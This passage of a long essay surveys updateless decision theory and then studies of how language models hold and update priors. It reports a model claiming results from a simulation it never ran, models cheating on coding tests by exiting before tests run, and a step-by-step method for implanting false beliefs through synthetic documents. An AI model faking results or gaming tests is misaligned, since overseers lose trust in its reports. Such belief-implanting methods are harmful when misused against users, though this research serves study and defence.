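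One reply is that ordinary Bayesians have a similar problem. Someone might start with a high credence that God, who otherwise never intervenes, rewards people after death for not eating apples. Nothing she sees in her lifetime counts against this, so she never eats one. Dogmatic priors can similarly stop an updating agent from exploring. On this view, the remedy is a more reasonable prior rather than a different decision theory. Demski answers that UDT has both this problem and the lizard problem, which is harder to solve. Unlike the woman, who has no evidence against her hypothesis, the agent on Earth has evidence that it is not in Lizard World, but under UDT it must still include the lizards in its calculations.

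Another reply is that for every world that rewards a policy, another may penalise it, so the effects cancel. Demski accepts that this makes the problem less general than the original argument suggested, but doubts that all the effects will cancel.

The risk also depends on how far back the agent goes for its prior. Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, reports that supporters of UDT disagree about this. Some would use a prior from before the agent existed, with no knowledge of the universe. If UDT also covers beliefs about mathematics, an agent could follow a bad strategy forever because one of those beliefs was once wrong.

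Wyeth prefers an agent that uses everything it now knows to choose commitments for the future. The agent would sign Nesov's contract if it expected Omega, but would refuse an offer it hadn't expected. Even this agent could harm itself if it were free to make permanent commitments when it was first created and knew almost nothing.

### Open-minded updatelessness

As *Embedded Agency* points out, UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) consider agents that can't. They worry particularly about advanced AI systems that commit themselves early to gain an advantage over others, before they have thought of everything relevant.

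Their main example is a version of Chicken in which Alice and another driver head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare to keep going. The other driver can predict Alice's policy perfectly and moves first, and Alice sees his move before making her own. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he will swerve, but if her policy is to swerve when he dares, he will dare.

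Alice should therefore commit to daring, unless the driver might be "crazy", meaning that he dares whatever her policy is. In that case, her best policy depends on how likely he is to be crazy.

| Alice's policy if he dares | Normal driver | Crazy driver | Expected result if 5% are crazy | Expected result if 50% are crazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

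She should swerve if the probability that he is crazy exceeds 1/10. But suppose it has never occurred to her that he might be. She commits to daring because she expects him to swerve, and she thinks of crazy drivers only after he dares.

A closed-minded agent ignores the new idea and keeps its commitment. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have had at the start, given what it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that this revised prior favours. If Alice decides that she should have given each kind of driver a probability of 1/2, she swerves.

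This is different from conditionalizing on what the other driver did. If she decides that crazy drivers should have had a probability of only 0.05, daring is still the better policy by her revised prior. A normal driver would have foreseen that policy and swerved, so the other driver must be crazy, and she is about to crash. An open-minded updateless agent keeps going anyway, because by its revised prior daring was worth −0.5 and swerving −1.

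An agent may have reason to revise its prior when its awareness grows, or when philosophical reflection leads it to think that the prior didn't follow any reasonable principle. Macé and colleagues don't propose a general method for choosing the new prior, and they doubt that reverse Bayesianism is one. Like Levi, they let an agent reject its old standards, but they also have it reconsider the commitments it based on those standards.

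Open-mindedness makes the agent dynamically inconsistent, since Alice planned to dare and then swerves. A normal driver could exploit this. If he foresees that his daring will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve, he will dare, and she will get −1 instead of 0. A closed-minded Alice would avoid this but would crash into every crazy driver. She could compromise by being open-minded only when nobody could exploit it, but in this game that means daring, which is worth −5 by her revised prior. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior, and they think following that policy matters more.

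A reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment loses value. The reply was that revoking one loses no expected value when judged by the revised prior, and that an agent that knows its awareness is limited has reason to defer to its better-informed later self. This is convincing if the agent's awareness really has improved, but if an opponent chose which possibilities to bring to its attention, its later view may be more complete without being a better guide.

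### Which updates are safe

Demski proposes Eventual Learning as a compromise between updating and not updating. The agent always follows UDT with some prior, but that prior includes more of its evidence over time. For example, it might include everything the agent learned more than a year ago. If Omega came every week with a newly tossed coin, this agent would pay every time it was asked, because its prior would not yet include the toss. If Omega kept using one old toss, the agent would stop paying after a year, having lost $5,200, although before the toss it would have preferred to commit to paying forever. Demski offers the proposal to illustrate the conflict between UDT and learning, and does not necessarily endorse it as a norm.

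Martín Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that there is no general way to tell which updates are safe, because any piece of information might be useful in some situations and harmful in others. Knowing a digit of pi might help an agent with its mathematics but make it refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging that uses that digit. In Chicken, an agent that responds to its opponent's move can avoid a crash, but the opponent can exploit this.

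An updateless agent has to decide beforehand what its actions may depend on, and agents with different priors will decide differently. If the agent instead learned everything and then used all of that information to choose which parts to act on, it would lose the advantage of not responding to the information. It would still be updateless if it learned everything but made that choice independently of what it learned.

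Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it responds in whatever way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the difficulty is deciding how future actions should depend on information. Two agents in a game of Chicken might both follow their priors correctly and still crash, if each thinks the other will probably give way and commits to not giving way before thinking any further.

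Demski answers that a theory can rest on the assumption that certain updates are safe, as long as its recommendations are still fairly sensible when they aren't. An agent can also accept some of Omega's offers and refuse others. Suppose it has $500 and Omega will make five offers based on the same toss. If the agent accepts n of them, it ends up with 500 − 100n dollars after tails and 500 + 10,000n after heads. Under UDT, it accepts all five, which leaves it with nothing after tails. Demski suggests maximizing the product of the two amounts, as if the agent's selves after heads and after tails were bargaining. The product is largest when n is 2. Soto replies that this divides the agent's choices between learning and commitment, but the agent must still choose one or the other for each offer.

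### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, develops the bargaining idea into a proposal. His example is a very powerful AI that is supposed to learn what people value. Its designers know that people value either puppies or rainbows, think the two equally likely, and expect the AI to find out which almost at once. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies and 0 otherwise, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows and 0 otherwise. Under UDT, the AI sensibly makes whatever people turn out to value, which is worth 95 in expectation, compared with 50 for always making rainbows.

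But people might also care about what happens in possible worlds where they have different values. Demski calls hypotheses on which they do "nosy neighbours". If people value puppies, they also want puppies in the world where they value rainbows, and vice versa. The numbers change as follows.

| Policy | Worth if people value puppies | Worth if people value rainbows | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
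| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

UDT now tells the AI to make rainbows even after it has learned that people value puppies.

Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the AI does what an updating agent would do, which gives 90 to the puppy hypothesis and 100 to the rainbow hypothesis. Otherwise it chooses the policy with the largest product of gains over these amounts. Here, any policy that is better than the fallback for one hypothesis is worse for the other, so the AI follows the fallback and makes what people value. If rainbows were easier to make in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world, both hypotheses could gain from a trade.

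The result still maximizes expected utility under some prior. The fallback ties for best if the puppy hypothesis has weight 10/19 and the rainbow hypothesis 9/19. Demski calls such weights the "fair" prior, as opposed to the "honest" prior of 1/2 each, which represents what the designers believe.

One reader objected that if both hypotheses really are nosy, the AI is right to always make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make. Demski accepts this if an even mixture of the two hypotheses best describes what people want. But people may have definite values that they haven't yet identified, and Demski wants a guarantee that the AI will serve those values. The proposal guarantees only that each hypothesis does at least as well as it would with an updating AI. If people value rainbows, always making rainbows would have been worth twice as much to them.

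The method breaks down if two hypotheses have exactly opposite values. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the product is zero for every policy that harms neither, and the rule can't favour even a policy that clearly benefits all the other hypotheses. Demski suggests that satisfying a large enough coalition of hypotheses might suffice.

The outcome can also depend on how we divide the prior into hypotheses. In counterfactual mugging, if heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying only loses money under the tails hypothesis, so the agent falls back on refusing. If "the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis, paying gains $4,950 on average under it, so the agent pays. The division therefore partly determines what the agent updates on, and Soto argues that there is no general solution to the problem of deciding what to update on. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a summary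 Demski last edited in May 2026, lists Geometric UDT as the latest of the main proposals.

### Practical regret and accuracy

After the coin lands tails, the updating agent's credence in tails is 1, which is perfectly accurate. Before the toss, it would have paid up to $4,950 to stop itself from acting on that credence. It would have paid nothing to avoid having the credence, because it expected conditionalization to be the most accurate way of updating. The money it receives after heads depends on what it would have done after tails, but the accuracy of its credence doesn't depend on what it would have believed if the coin had landed the other way.

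An agent can also regret its prior for practical reasons while still thinking it accurate. Suppose Alice starts with a probability of 1/2 that the other driver is crazy, so her policy is to swerve. The driver dares, she swerves, and she later learns that he was normal. If she had been certain that crashes are harmless, she would have been committed to daring, and he would have given way. She can wish she had held this belief while still thinking it false. She would not have wanted it before she knew what kind of driver he was, because by her own prior it would have given her an expected payoff of −5 instead of −1.

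UDT keeps an agent from regretting its policy, but the agent can still wish it had started with a different prior. Suppose a being pays $1,000 to anyone whose initial credence that a certain coin would land heads was 0.9. An updateless agent that started at 0.5 can't get the money by following any policy. It expects a credence of 0.9 to have a Brier score 0.16 worse than its own, but unless it has a lot of money at stake on the coin, it will judge that starting at 0.9 would have been better for it.

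To rule out such cases, we would have to assume that the world responds only to what an agent would do, never to how it reasons. Demski says no known theorem shows that an updateless agent would choose to remain updateless, and expects any such theorem to need an assumption like this. Macé and colleagues allow that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded for a related reason, since others may find a fixed policy easier to predict and therefore more credible.

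## What plays the part of a prior in a trained network

In these thought experiments, a theorist chooses each agent's prior. Engineers usually don't write down a prior for a neural network. Instead, they adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until it does well on a training task. The weights then normally stay fixed while people use the network, so the probabilities it produces depend only on the weights and its context, all the input it has received so far.

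A determination thesis is therefore trivially true of such a network, just as a thermostat's construction and the room temperature together determine whether it turns on the heating. It is less obvious whether the network responds to its context by conditionalizing on a prior and, if so, where that prior came from.

### Learning a prior from coins

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains how training can produce a Bayesian predictor although nobody programs Bayes' rule into it. Suppose a network has to predict coin tosses one at a time. For each training sequence, a program picks a coin's bias uniformly at random from 0 to 1, tosses the coin ten times and scores the network's predictions. The program never shows the network the bias, but the network has a memory, so it can use the earlier tosses to predict the later ones. This memory starts in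 the same state for every sequence.

Coins biased towards heads are more likely to start with two heads, so they produce a larger share of the training sequences that begin this way than of all training sequences. Among the sequences that begin with two heads, the third toss lands heads three quarters of the time. The network receives the same input for each of them, so it gets the best average score by giving heads a probability of 3/4. An agent with an even prior over biases would reach the same figure by conditionalizing on two heads. The same reasoning applies to every other beginning, and after h heads in n tosses the best prediction is (h + 1) / (n + 2).

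The general argument uses the logarithmic score. Let P(θ) be the probability that training picks task θ, and let π(x) be the probability that the network gives to a whole sequence x. Its penalty for that sequence is −log π(x), so its average penalty is the sum over all sequences of

−P(x) × log π(x), where P(x) = P(θ1) × P(x | θ1) + P(θ2) × P(x | θ2) + ...

The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so the average is lowest when π equals P. A network that reaches this minimum assigns each new observation the probability that P assigns it conditional on the earlier ones. It has learned to conditionalize, and its prior over tasks is the distribution that the training tasks came from.

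This is close to Greaves and Wallace's proof that an agent expects conditionalization to be the most accurate plan. Their agent calculates the expectation from its own credences, whereas here the expectation comes from the training data, so an engineer can choose the network's prior by choosing what to train it on. For example, an engineer could train a second network on coins that are mostly close to fair, with biases spread as if someone had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails.

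| Tosses so far | Best prediction of heads, all biases equally likely in training | Best prediction of heads, mostly near-fair coins in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 heads in 2 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 8 heads in 10 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 80 heads in 100 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses from coins of every bias. Its memory came to work much like a counter of heads and tails, in which "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" lead to the same state.

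In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks in which an agent chooses repeatedly between two levers with unknown payoffs. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal Bayesian agents. The researchers could also translate each kind of agent's memory states into the other's and still get nearly the right outputs, which suggests that the two perform similar calculations. Training runs that began from different random weights all converged on the same behaviour. Because training removes almost all trace of these starting weights, they are not the network's prior in any useful sense, even though they come first.

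*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states that the result holds only if the network can represent the ideal predictor and training fully converges. Even then, the score doesn't constrain how the network responds to sequences that training never produces. Ortega and colleagues note that the network's predictions for such sequences, including ones longer than those in training, depend on how it happens to generalize. Conditionalization similarly doesn't specify how to respond to evidence with a credence of 0.

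### When the prior is broader than the training tasks

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast collection of texts. GPT-3, a model from 2020, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the model does this by inferring a hidden concept that the examples share. Training encourages this kind of inference because a passage in a long document is easier to predict if the model has inferred what the whole document is about.

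Xie and colleagues supported this with a proof and with experiments on small artificial texts, where two kinds of network learned in context. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* points out that the proof concerns an ideal predictor trained on a particular statistical mixture, and does not show that a language model performs Bayesian inference on arbitrary prompts.

If a network's prior were its training distribution, the network should do badly on tasks that were not in its training data. Suppose a network has to continue straight lines through the origin from a few noisy points, and every line in training had a slope of 1 or 3. A Bayesian with that prior would always predict a slope between 1 and 3, no matter how many points it saw on a line with a slope of 5.

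In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this on an eight-dimensional version of the problem. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on different numbers of tasks and compared them with two ideal predictors. The first has a prior that covers only the training tasks. The second has a bell-shaped prior that covers every possible task of this kind, and it makes the same predictions as ridge regression, a standard statistical method.

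With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers closely matched the first predictor and failed on new tasks. With more tasks, they began to diverge from it. The main transformer had a threshold between about 16,000 and 33,000 tasks. Below it, more training data for each task pushed the network towards the prior that covered only the training tasks. Above it, more data pushed the network towards ridge regression, and it could then solve new tasks. The network moved towards ridge regression even though the first predictor would have scored better on the training tasks.

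Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian with respect to the training distribution. But ridge regression is itself conditionalization on a prior, so the networks trained on more diverse tasks still behaved much like Bayesians with a broader prior than their training called for. Other engineering choices also affected the prior. Penalizing large weights more heavily lowered the threshold, and making the network bigger raised it. The training tasks alone therefore don't determine a network's prior, and someone who knew only what a network was trained on could be wrong about how it would treat an unfamiliar case.

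### A prior over texts

In one sense, every language model conditionalizes perfectly, whatever its weights are. A model gives a probability to each possible next token after any beginning. The review *Everything Is Prediction* describes how multiplying these probabilities together gives a probability for every possible text. This distribution over texts is a prior, and each of the model's predictions is exactly the prior's conditional probability of the next token given the text so far.

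The result is as uninformative as the larger priors we could construct for the Olympic sprinter after his change of mind. It would hold even for an untrained network that produced gibberish. A useful test therefore needs a stricter condition, such as that the prior over texts treats a series of coin tosses as repeated tosses of one coin.

If someone knows that all the tosses come from one coin, the order of the tosses shouldn't matter to her. Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable if every reordering has the same probability. De Finetti proved that a predictor treats an endless sequence of tosses as exchangeable if and only if its predictions come from conditionalizing some prior over the coin's possible biases.

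Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. After n observations, the next one and the kth one from now must have the same probability of taking any given value z:

P(next is z | data so far) = P(kth from now is z | data so far).

A predictor therefore can't change its prediction, on average, by generating further data from it. Suppose the coin network with the even prior has processed ten tosses, seven of them heads, so it gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 0.667. It then generates an eleventh toss using this probability. If the toss is heads, the prediction rises to 0.692, and if it is tails, the prediction falls to 0.615. The average, weighted by 2/3 and 1/3, is still 0.667.

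Falck and colleagues gave language models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the results of 50 coin tosses and repeatedly had them generate more. Over the next 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, although GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. Over the next 100, more models fell outside that range. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly fell outside it even in the shorter runs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also fell outside it when the data described patients' symptoms and diseases in words.

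The failures matter if people use a model to fill in missing data. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to predict the rest. If the model fails the test, its prediction for patient 100 can depend on whether it fills in that patient first or last, even though the order of the patients carries no information about them.

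However, long sequences are a severe test. A model that followed Bayes' rule but had a 1% chance of making an error at each step would have a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this and rely mainly on the shorter sequences. A later paper, *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), applies the test directly to the probabilities inside the model, to separate changes in its predictions from random variation from sampling.

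A model that fails still has a prior, because it still conditionalizes on its prior over texts, but that prior treats later tosses differently from earlier ones. This may be sensible for most texts, where the order of sentences usually matters, but it is wrong for a coin. Models are also sensitive to the order of the examples in their prompts. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) cites *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) for the finding that models are Bayesian only on average over the possible orders. A user can't rely on that average, because the evidence in any one conversation arrives in a single order.

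### Learning what a traveller wants

The coin experiments involve a simple hidden quantity and only one kind of evidence. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) sets a task closer to ordinary use. A model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated traveller with fixed but hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the traveller chose. The researchers compared the model with a Bayesian program that starts with equal credences in all 624 possible sets of preferences and conditionalizes on each choice. They also trained some models further, either on the traveller's actual choices or on the Bayesian program's recommendations, many of which were wrong.

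| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the correct choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Most of the original models hardly improved after the first round, and extending the task to 30 rounds didn't help much. The models did better with real people, even after a single interaction, but again learned nothing from further rounds. Qiu and colleagues think the models were relying on sound general expectations, such as that people like cheap flights. With real people, then, the models behaved like agents with a good prior who ignore their evidence.

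Training on the Bayesian program's mistaken guesses worked better than training on the right answers, probably because the guesses show how confident one should be when little is known. The benefit carried over to tasks outside the training. When recommending hotels, the Gemma model trained on the program's guesses was right 66% of the time, compared with 53% for the one trained on correct choices and 37% for the original model.

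A further experiment suggests that a model doesn't always act on everything it has learned. The researchers asked models to rate the traveller's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5, and calculated recommendations from the answers. These recommendations were generally more accurate than the ones the models gave when asked directly.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked for the beliefs inside the retrained Gemma models. The model trained on the Bayesian program's guesses agreed with that program 84% of the time, and the one trained on correct choices 69% of the time. Shuffling the evidence made no significant difference to either model. The researchers then used probes, which are simple statistical tools, to read estimates of the traveller's preferences from the networks' middle layers.

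The network trained on correct choices did not use all the information in its estimates about the traveller when it made recommendations. Replacing those estimates with the other network's made its recommendations more Bayesian, but still not as good as the other network's own. So it had both poorer beliefs about the traveller and a poorer way of turning beliefs into recommendations. If we inferred its prior from its recommendations alone, as we might infer a person's from their bets, we would get a different prior from the one inside the network.

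### Holding on to a first answer

Other studies examine how a model's opinion changes as it reasons step by step. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) asked six models about future events, controversial opinions and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. A separate model read the reasoning and estimated each model's confidence at each step. The researchers then checked whether a model's starting confidence predicted the direction in which its confidence would move. By the reflection principle, a Bayesian's starting confidence shouldn't predict that direction.

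A model's starting belief usually predicted how that belief changed. The score is the slope of a line relating the change in belief to the starting belief, so it should be zero. It was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions, which means that models tended to become more convinced of whatever they first thought. The average was 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for controversial opinions. At 0.10, a belief that starts at 0.8 moves up by 0.03 more in each step than one that starts at 0.5. Telling the models to think critically made little difference on average. On the forecasting questions, models with scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions.

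He and colleagues interpret a positive score as a departure from Bayesian updating, but an agent with a poor prior could get one while following Bayes' rule exactly. Suppose an agent gives a credence of 0.6 to each of a hundred claims, 80 of which are true, and then receives conclusive evidence about them all. Its average credence rises to 0.8. If it is equally underconfident about claims to which it gives 0.4, its credences will on average move away from 0.5, which an outsider could have predicted but the agent couldn't have predicted from its own credences. Falck and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over data that the model generates. In He and colleagues' experiments, much of the movement came from the models' own reasoning, which makes entrenchment a more natural explanation than initial underconfidence, but the score alone can't distinguish the two.

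The tendency isn't universal. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used similar measures on models that searched a large set for the best candidate as results arrived. These models overreacted. They seem to have lost most of their prior belief in the first step, and their later updates were closer to what a Bayesian would do. He and colleagues also mention an experiment by Gupta and others in which models began with a biased opinion about a coin but followed Bayes' rule fairly well after many tosses. How much a model's first opinion counts therefore seems to depend on the task, whereas a single prior with fixed conditional credences would determine how much it should count in each task.

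### Credences in separate conversations

A more direct test is to ask a model for its prior and likelihoods, calculate the posterior they imply, and compare it with the posterior the model states. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) does this with questions about whether a man and a woman are each a doctor or a nurse. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the man is a doctor and a 40% chance that the woman is, and says that 60% of doctors of either sex perform surgery but only 5% of nurses do. After learning that both perform surgery, it should raise these chances to 97% for the man and 89% for the woman. If it gives the same figure for both, perhaps because that sounds fairer, its stated credences are inconsistent. The experiment also varied whether GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated their likelihoods first or last. *BASIL* (2025) uses a similar comparison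 to study models that change their opinions to please a user.

Filbry and colleagues went further and looked for Dutch books. They took 30 situations based on forecasting questions and asked three models for probabilities of related events. For example, a film can't get a rating of at least 95% without getting at least 90%. If a model gives the first event a probability of 0.3 and the second 0.2, a bookmaker can sell it a one-dollar ticket on the first for 30 cents and buy one from it on the second for 20 cents. The model then loses at least 10 cents whatever happens.

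When the models answered each question in a separate conversation, they were open to a Dutch book in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they answered the same questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The weights were the same in both settings, but in a single conversation a model can see its earlier answers and make later ones consistent with them.

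They also tested updating. In one task, models had to identify an invented protein from a series of experiments, and the prompt supplied both the prior and the probabilities of every result. When models answered immediately, the probability they gave to the right protein ended up at least 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian. The newer models' posteriors were almost exactly right when they reasoned in writing first. In a game of twenty questions about animals, the best of these models stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten answers.

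When the calculation was too hard to do in writing, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a computer simulation but reported results from one it hadn't run. When it could run code, it wrote a proper simulation and matched the exact Bayesian answer. The failures in earlier studies are therefore poor evidence of what a current system can do with time and tools, since most of those studies tested older models or models that answered immediately.

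But being able to conditionalize is different from having a prior. Unlike the coin network's weights, which contained both a prior and a way of updating it, the weights in the protein task supplied only the way of updating. The prior was in the prompt, and a user could have replaced it by editing a line. If we gave such a model the error rates of the doctor's test, it could calculate a credence of 0.45 from a prior of 0.01, or 0.90 from a prior of 0.10, without being committed to either prior.

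If nobody supplies a prior, the answers a model gives in separate conversations could not all come from one probability function, which suggests that it has no single prior for claims about the world. It does have a single prior over texts, and this may help to explain the inconsistency. On Xie and colleagues' account, a model treats the wording of a prompt as a clue to what kind of text it is in. It might then give a different number when a question is worded as a bookmaker would put it than when it is worded as a film fan would, even though the wording is no evidence about the film. The model would still be conditionalizing correctly at the level of texts.

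This limits how far the no-regret argument applies, because the argument assumes that an agent's present credences come from conditionalizing the prior it is judging. A model can answer 0.45 in one conversation and, with the same weights and evidence, answer in another that 0.45 was far too low, because the two answers need not come from the same prior over illnesses. Such a model resembles Hedden's physicist, who changes his mind three times in a day, more than Levi's inquirer, who revises a standard for a reason. The later answer is no more likely to be right than the earlier one unless something in the second conversation, such as more time to reason, makes it so.

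## Changing the prior of a trained system

Engineers can change a language model's weights by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, usually on far fewer texts than it first learned from. This is the nearest thing a trained system has to a change of prior. Giving the model more time to reason can change its answers, but not its weights. A capable enough system might one day rewrite itself or train its own successor, and it would then matter whether it chose a different prior for the successor.

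### Training compared with new evidence

Suppose the coin network with the even prior sees two tails. Its prediction of heads falls from 1/2 to 1/4, but returns to 1/2 when a new sequence starts. If an engineer then successfully trains it further on coins that mostly land heads, with biases spread as if someone had already seen nine heads and one tail, it will start every sequence at 0.90, and two tails will lower its prediction only to 0.75. Evidence in the context selects a row in the doctors' table of results and credences, while training rewrites the table, including the rows for evidence the network has never received.

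For each training text, the training program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the probability the network gives to that text. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that makes the text more probable. Because the network uses the same weights in every context, its responses elsewhere shift too. If training on a text E amounted to conditionalizing on it, the new probabilities π′ would have to satisfy

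π′(x | c) = π(x | E, c)

for every context c and every continuation x. Nothing in the procedure enforces this, and it can clearly fail. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training the model Qwen3 on documents claiming that Qwen3 believes something false. Afterwards the model acted as if the falsehood were true when its instructions called it Qwen3, but not otherwise. When the claim was in the prompt instead, the model acted as if Qwen3 had the belief, but not as if the belief were true. *Negation neglect* concerns a related failure, in which models don't learn the negations in their training texts.

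### Inserting a belief

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, developed a method for changing one belief at a time. They write a detailed description of a world in which some claim is true. A language model then lists the kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, and writes and revises tens of thousands of these documents. They then train the target model on the documents as if they were ordinary text. They count a model as believing a claim if its behavior is consistent with the claim in a wide range of contexts.

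The claims included false news stories, a baking temperature of 450°F for cakes instead of 350°F, and a law of gravity in which force falls with the cube of distance instead of the square. The models came to accept all but the most implausible claims. In the strictest test, the researchers showed a model the true and false versions together and asked which was right. The more the false version conflicted with the model's existing knowledge, the less the model believed it. One model used the inverse-cube law to solve a physics problem but rejected it when shown both laws.

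*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply models hold such beliefs. The researchers inserted 24 false claims into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They measured whether a model used the claim in distantly related tasks (such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget), whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements.

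Putting the claim in the prompt worked well for related tasks, but the model tended to abandon the belief when challenged. Most beliefs inserted by training persisted, even when the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false. The trained models often defended the claims in debates with another model, and longer reasoning made almost no difference. The internal evidence was less clear. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most of the inserted claims as true, but probes designed to find inserted falsehoods detected all but the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference needn't mean disbelief, because the probes may respond to something odd about synthetic documents.

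Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept any claim placed in a specially marked part of its prompt. They then measured how often it acted on false claims that had not been in its training, without mentioning the prompt as their source. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims, and 86% after training on 10,000. This comes close to a pure change of evidential standards, because the training changed how the model responds to a kind of evidence, regardless of the claim. The new standard is not very robust, however, since the model gave up its claims under user pushback more often than models trained on one claim each.

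### Effects on other beliefs and later training

If an agent learns something about one company by conditionalization, its credences in unrelated matters stay the same, but training is less selective. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on documents about AI systems with unusual habits, such as promoting themselves. The models came to treat invented organisations mentioned in the documents as real, but they also became much more inclined to treat well-known fictional things as real.

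The researchers could reduce the damage by "grafting". A chatbot starts as a base model that only predicts text, and later training turns it into an assistant. They trained the base model on the documents, then added the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B.

| | Original model | Trained directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the documents' invented entities are real | 25% | 95% | 98% |
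| Probability that the Tyrell Corporation (from *Blade Runner*) is real | 3% | 53% | 18% |
| Probability that Harry Potter is real | 1% | 55% | 25% |
| Decisiveness of preferences (0 to 100) | 65 | 33 | 45 |

The last row measures how consistently a model prefers one thing to another. A model that picks the same member of each pair 80% of the time would score 60. Direct training roughly halved the score, so it changed the model's beliefs partly by making it less coherent. Grafting sometimes weakened the habits the documents were supposed to teach, especially in a larger model.

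*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tests whether training a model to hold a false belief also changes the related beliefs that should change with it. For example, a model that comes to believe in a new planet should also expect astronomy textbooks to change. A model with 3 billion parameters updated related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion parameters was better at leaving unrelated beliefs alone but didn't always update the related ones.

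An inserted belief may also affect what a model learns next, as a prior would. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how the models should behave, then gave them identical further training. The models could end up with different values depending on the earlier documents, much as people with different priors draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

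But in *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a case where the inserted belief did not have the intended effect. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests, for instance by ending the program before any test runs, can start behaving badly in other ways. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent this by first training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model endorsed this view in every test of belief, including debates. After it learned to cheat, however, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over several runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. Putting a similar message in the prompt while the model learned to cheat did prevent the harm.

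When the documents linked cheating to ethical views that the model had not previously associated with it, models that learned to cheat did adopt those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations but do not easily override old ones. Tests of a model's current behavior may therefore not reveal the prior with which it starts its next round of training.

### Why a bad prior may not correct itself

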